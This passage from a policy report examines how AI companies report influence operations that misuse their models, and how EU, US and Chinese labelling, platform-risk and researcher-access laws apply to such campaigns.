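| Share of cases that outsiders confirmed | None of the four |

Readers can misinterpret a rise in bans if a company doesn't publish how many accounts it reviewed. Suppose a company reviews 1,000 accounts in one year and bans 100, then reviews 4,000 the next year and bans 200. Its bans have doubled, but the share of reviewed accounts that it banned has fallen from 10% to 5%. That share also depends on how the company picks accounts to review, so the company would need to explain its selection method too.

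OpenAI acknowledges that much of the activity it investigates falls into a "gray zone" between innocent use and abuse. Meta estimates in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that about one in ten of its content removals was a mistake. That figure covers all kinds of content, so the rate for influence operations could be much higher or lower. Successful appeals would show only the minimum number of mistaken bans. If 20 out of 1,000 banned users won their appeals, at least 2% of the bans were wrong, but other innocent users may not have appealed.

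Detection times would help readers judge claims of early action. Anthropic says it disrupted the French agency's network early, before it could build a real audience. But the network ran for at least 11 weeks, since its sites were already publishing on 11 September 2025 and Anthropic's report covers disruptions from December onwards. Anthropic doesn't say when the agency first used Claude, so the time its own systems took to detect the misuse may be different. An average detection time would also leave out operations that a company never finds, which makes detection look faster than it is.

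The source of the first lead shows how much a company depends on others. Google credits two leads to the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, which studies online manipulation, and one to Meta. A company that relied mostly on such tips would probably miss operations that outsiders weren't following.

Outside confirmation should count only if it rests on separate evidence, such as Fortune's interview with Aaronson or Meta's account records. An article that repeats OpenAI's findings should not count. Companies should also say which part of a case others have confirmed. In the Burke case, reporters could check the misuse of researchers' names far more easily than the link to Russia.

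### What operators can learn from a report

Operators can learn from detailed reports what gives them away. Anyone who read about the "Svetofor coalition" can now check translations for similar mistakes. Some operators already study their opponents closely, such as the data-centre operators, who analysed Facebook's detection systems and planned backup accounts and separate activity for each account.

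Operators learn from losing their accounts, and it is hard to tell how much more they learn from published reports. Meta says that Doppelganger, a long-running Russian operation that imitates real websites, has split into smaller campaigns after years of defensive pressure. That pressure included blocked advertisements and removed accounts as well as public reports, so the change can't be attributed to the reports alone.

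Companies can publish the names of websites and accounts they have blocked while keeping the exact rules of their detectors secret. An operator who knew the rules could correct a mistranslated word in seconds, but servers and established accounts are harder to replace. The operator already knows about the blocks, and small platforms without their own investigators can use the list. Sharing it privately first, as OpenAI did with Meta in the Burke case, gives other companies a chance to examine the accounts before the operator deletes them.

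Publishing most of the six figures would reveal very little. For example, it wouldn't help someone running an influence operation to know that a company upheld 20 appeals last year. Detection times are more sensitive, because someone who knew that operations from one country usually lasted 11 weeks before being detected could plan to change accounts after ten. Publishing a yearly median for all influence operations would avoid most of that risk. The need for secrecy can justify withholding a detection rule, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI left the number of banned accounts out of its June report.

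## Legal duties and access for outside researchers

Companies can leave awkward figures out of their misuse reports because they publish those reports voluntarily. Laws in the European Union, the United States and China do impose some duties on providers and platforms, mostly to label machine-made content or assess risks. A few of these duties also apply to whoever runs a campaign, but a regulator has to identify them first.

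### The EU's labelling rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. The EU delayed only one part of the article, the duty to mark generated content. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so the whole article now applies. The same amendment delayed until December 2027 the rules for systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour, which the Act treats as high-risk.

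The table lists the three Article 50 duties relevant to influence operations and two from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

| Duty | Whom it binds | What would show a breach | Does it reach a covert foreign operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI (AI Act, Article 50(1)) | Providers of chatbots, agents and social media bots | A conversation in which the system never discloses that it is AI | Only if the operator counts as the bot's provider |
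| Mark generated content so that software can recognise it (Article 50(2)) | Providers of generative systems | Unedited output without a mark, or no means of detecting the mark | Usually not |
| Label deepfakes and some texts on public matters (Article 50(4)) | Anyone who uses AI professionally | An unlabelled text, with proof that AI wrote it and nobody properly reviewed it | Yes, if the operator expects an audience in the EU |
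| Assess and reduce the risk of manipulation (DSA, Articles 34 and 35) | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | A risk assessment that ignores a known problem, or inadequate measures against it | No |
| Give researchers access to data (DSA, Article 40) | The same platforms and search engines | Refusal of a valid request, or needless obstacles | No |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads Article 50, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the article's meaning. The Commission lists "AI bots on social networks and media" among the systems that must identify themselves. Agents must disclose that they are AI, including when somebody asks, and on whose behalf they are acting.

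An influence operation would no longer be covert if its agents obeyed this rule. But the duty falls on the provider, which the Act defines as whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An operator who builds agents from an open-weight model might fit this definition, but covert operators avoid using their own names. The duty also doesn't apply when a person passes on the model's text, as the Kenyan operator apparently did by copying batches of posts.

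The duty to label text better suits fake news sites. It covers text published to inform the public about matters such as politics or public health. The European Commission includes opinions as well as facts, so a long comment about electricity prices might qualify. A private letter to a legislator wouldn't, because it isn't published.

The labelling duty has two main exceptions. One is for people using AI in a purely personal capacity, which doesn't cover a paid propagandist. The other is for text that a competent person has reviewed and for which somebody takes editorial responsibility. The review must include fact-checking, and the responsible person or organisation should publish contact details. To legally publish its 8,913 articles today without labels, the French agency would have to check each one. At 20 minutes per article, that would take about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half for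 one full-time employee.

However, a company that commissions an advertisement without deciding how the agency uses AI has no labelling duty of its own. By analogy, a politician who pays for favourable articles without asking how they are written might not have one either.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two. An agency with a turnover of €1 million would face a fine of at most €30,000, far less than the $600,000 a year that one Russian operator planned to spend on a single project in Africa. Anyone who suspects a breach, including an outside researcher, can complain to the authorities.

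Anyone can see that a label is missing, but to prove a breach the regulator must also show that a model wrote the text, which may require a watermark or the provider's usage records. Even when present, the label would tell readers only that AI was involved. A campaign could invent a thousand citizens, disclose that AI had helped with each of their comments, and still deceive readers about who was paying for them.

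### What the code of practice asks for text

A voluntary code published in June 2026 gives companies a way to show that they comply with the marking and labelling rules. Companies that don't sign must show that their own methods are adequate. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the section for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the Commission's list, but the law still binds them if they offer generative systems in the EU.

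According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, signatories are to mark content with both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. They must also offer the public a free way to detect these marks. Metadata disappears when somebody copies text from a chatbot into a comment box, so detection on social media depends mostly on the watermark, which is weak in short texts.

The law firm PLMJ reports that the final code treats watermark detection in free-form text as less reliable and limits access to specialists. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their text detectors in the same way. This restriction is harder to reconcile with the Commission's guidelines, which require providers to make detection available to people who may be exposed to the content. Specialist access is probably the better policy for text while error rates remain uncertain, but the Commission should clarify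 whether it satisfies the law.

The code also mentions a third method, logging, in which a provider keeps a record or digital fingerprint of its system's output. According to a summary on Mondaq, the first draft suggested logging for cases such as text, where neither metadata nor watermarks are reliable. The final version makes it optional. Logging could be the most useful of the three methods against astroturfing, because a provider could match even a very short comment to its log if nobody had reworded it. But the provider would have to keep traces of everyone's output for as long as the check is supposed to work, including the output of people who had asked it to delete their chats.

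By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together, either by routing queries through a common standard or by adding a sign that shows which detector to use. An editor could then check a suspicious article without asking each company in turn.

Open-weight models are the largest gap. Free and open-source systems must comply with Article 50, but a model on its own is not a "system", so a developer can publish its parameters without a watermark. The European Commission only encourages developers to add one. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, asked for stronger requirements on open-weight models and public reporting in its comments on the code's second draft.

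Article 50 of the AI Act doesn't apply to platforms when they only carry other people's content. The Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks and labels, but a platform that removes them doesn't break the Act.

### What the Digital Services Act adds

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess every year how their services could harm elections and public debate, including through fake accounts and automated manipulation. They must then take reasonable measures against those risks and pay for an independent audit.

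These duties apply whether people or models write the posts, so a platform can't excuse a network of fake accounts by saying nobody proved AI was involved. But the DSA sets no maximum number of fake accounts and no required detection rate, so a regulator has to argue that the platform's measures were inadequate, which takes much longer than pointing to a missing label. One of the measures listed in Article 35 is to mark deceptive images, audio and video clearly, but that measure doesn't cover text.

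In December 2024, the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over its handling of election risks, after Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election. Romanian intelligence documents had described a coordinated TikTok campaign for one candidate. The case is about whether TikTok managed the risk properly, and it can't lead to penalties for the people behind the campaign.

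The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, potentially larger than the AI Act's. The Commission issued the first DSA fine in December 2025, fining X €120 million for breaches involving its paid blue check marks, its advertising archive and its obstruction of researchers' access to public data.

Some cases could fall under both laws, such as one involving a chatbot built into a large platform, as Grok is in X. The Commission enforces both laws in such cases, but according to the European Union, investigators may use information collected under one to enforce the other only if the company agrees. A company has little reason to agree if the evidence is damaging, so the Commission may have to request the same records twice.

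### Researchers' access to platform data

Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data. The first covers data that is already public, such as posts and their share counts. Eligible researchers don't have to work at a university, but they must study risks to the EU and be independent of commercial interests. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this access too burdensome.

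The second route, which opened on 29 October 2025, can provide data that the public never sees:

1. A researcher affiliated with a research organisation applies to a national regulator. The application has to explain why the data is necessary, who funds the work and how the team will protect people's privacy.
2. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides whether to approve the application. For many large platforms, that country is Ireland.
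3. If the regulator approves, it formally requests the data from the platform.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. It must then propose an alternative.

This access could greatly improve coordination research. With a platform's login and device records, researchers could check whether the accounts in a cluster flagged by a detector had a common operator, which none of the coordination studies could do reliably. Platforms will probably raise privacy and security objections to sharing these records. The law also covers only risks in the EU, so a researcher studying the Kenyan posts might not qualify.

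Researchers outside this system have lost much of their access. Twitter ended free access to its data interface in 2023, and reported prices for large-scale access started at about $42,000 a month. Pacheco et al. and Vargas et al. did their work before then. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let journalists and researchers follow the spread of public posts. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open to academic and non-profit researchers who apply, which leaves out many newsrooms.

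Legal risk discourages some of the remaining work. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over research that used data from its platform. A federal judge dismissed the case the following year and wrote that the suit was about punishing the group for its speech. Winning such a case still costs money, and a small research group may avoid a study that could provoke one. In December 2025, the US government imposed visa restrictions on five Europeans, including the heads of the Center and of the Global Disinformation Index, accusing them of promoting censorship.

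In 2024, after lawsuits and congressional investigations, Stanford University wound down most of the Stanford Internet Observatory, one of the three organisations behind the 2023 report by Goldstein and colleagues. In November 2025, the European Commission announced a European Centre for Democratic Resilience to help EU countries share information about foreign manipulation. A government centre can circulate warnings, but it is a poor substitute for independent researchers if the government is behind a campaign.

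### US law and its limits

US states have passed disclosure rules that are narrower than the EU's. California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. It defines a bot as an account whose posts are all or nearly all automated. The law therefore doesn't cover a worker who pastes in ChatGPT's text, or a bot that argues about an air-quality rule when no election is involved. SB 1159, the state's newer law on AI-written submissions to public agencies, covers some of what the bot law leaves out.

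To prove a breach of California's bot law, a prosecutor has to show automation and intent to mislead. The law binds the bot's user and imposes no duty on platforms. It covers foreign operators who contact Californians, but a California court can do little to enforce it against someone in St Petersburg.

California's AI Transparency Act requires providers with more than a million monthly users to mark generated images, video and audio and to offer a free detector. The law does not cover text, so it does little about written astroturfing.

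The First Amendment explains some of this caution. In 1995 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, so a law requiring every author of political posts to give a name would probably fail in court. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election content. Narrow laws against impersonating real people are easier to defend because they target a specific deception and do not restrict anonymous opinion.

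Federal authorities have sometimes acted against foreign operations by targeting their infrastructure. In July 2024 the Justice Department searched 968 X accounts linked to a Russian bot network that used AI to create fictitious Americans, and seized two internet domains the network had used to register the accounts. The department relied on sanctions and money-laundering law because the operators had paid for American domains on behalf of Russian intelligence. X suspended the accounts, but the operators remained out of the authorities' reach.

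The government has since given up much of its capacity to find such cases. In February 2025 the attorney general disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had shared leads with platforms. She also limited criminal charges under the foreign agents law to conduct that resembles traditional espionage. The State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation in April. In August the director of national intelligence announced deep cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center.

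Supporters of the closures argued that these offices had encouraged platforms to censor Americans. The concern is serious because companies find it hard to ignore a government tip about an account. But the government could have addressed it by publishing its requests to platforms or limiting its tips to technical evidence about foreign accounts. Closing the offices also ended work that had nothing to do with Americans' speech.

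### China's labelling rules

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and go further than Article 50. Providers must add visible labels to generated text and hidden labels to the file's metadata. People who post generated content must declare it. Platforms must check for hidden labels and other signs of generation, and mark a post as "suspected" AI content if they find such signs but no label or declaration.

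The rules thus require platforms to do what the EU only encourages. But a detector error may lead a platform to publicly mark an honest person's post, and detectors do badly on short posts. Users can also ask a provider for text without a visible label. The provider must then keep a record for at least six months, which the authorities can use to trace anonymous critics as well as propagandists.

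A breach is fairly easy to show if a provider's output lacks a label or a platform ignores one. But the measures regulate services offered to the public in China, so they would have done little to hinder the campaign against Takaichi, whose operators reportedly ran models on their own machines and posted on foreign platforms. A state is also unlikely to enforce its labelling rules against an operation it directs.

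### Audited detection and an observatory

Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms continuously run detectors on live traffic and open those detectors to public audits. The detectors would look for suspicious coordination, so nobody would have to decide which opinions were true. Advertising markets and app stores could drop platforms that didn't comply.

They doubt that voluntary measures will be enough, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. An audit could test this by repeating NATO StratCom COE's experiment with bought engagement. A platform can't improve its result on that test by choosing which networks to describe in a report.

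The proposed "AI Influence Observatory" would be a network of universities, non-governmental organisations and international bodies. It would agree on standards of evidence, combine technical data with journalism and whistleblowers' accounts, and give approved researchers a protected place to analyse data. For serious cross-border cases, an impartial body could investigate and publish its findings, which national regulators could use for fines or sanctions. This would help most when the evidence is split between companies, as it was in the Kenyan case. However, the proposal gives the observatory no power to demand the data it would need from those companies.

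Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse these tools to punish a platform selectively for political reasons, and that badly written rules could block new designs such as decentralised networks. They also note that domestic politicians are often among the most prolific sources of manipulation and may not want to restrict methods that help them, so they want the safeguards to cover parties, officeholders and party-linked media.

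False accusations are another danger, since people can discredit an opponent by calling her a bot. Some operators may also welcome exposure because it makes people distrust one another. Schroeder and colleagues nevertheless want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and to have a process for correcting mistakes. It would be safer to tell the account holder first and the public only after an investigation, because coordination detectors also flag genuine movements.

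They also suggest optional "AI shields" that would label posts likely to come from a swarm and let users hide them. These could run on a user's own device, which would protect privacy. But if the system learned from users' reports, a swarm could report its opponents and approve its own posts. They also propose having clearly labelled AI agents answer a campaign with accurate information, which they admit is their riskiest proposal. A government could use the same agents to drown out critics, so the proposal requires independent oversight and strict public rules.

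Cutting revenue is less intrusive. Platforms could refuse to pay for content that fake accounts had spread, ignore fake engagement when ranking posts, and publish audited figures on bot traffic. These measures would hurt spammers and the sellers of likes and followers. They would have less effect on a ministry or company that pays for a campaign without expecting advertising income, though ignoring fake engagement would still reduce the visibility it had bought.
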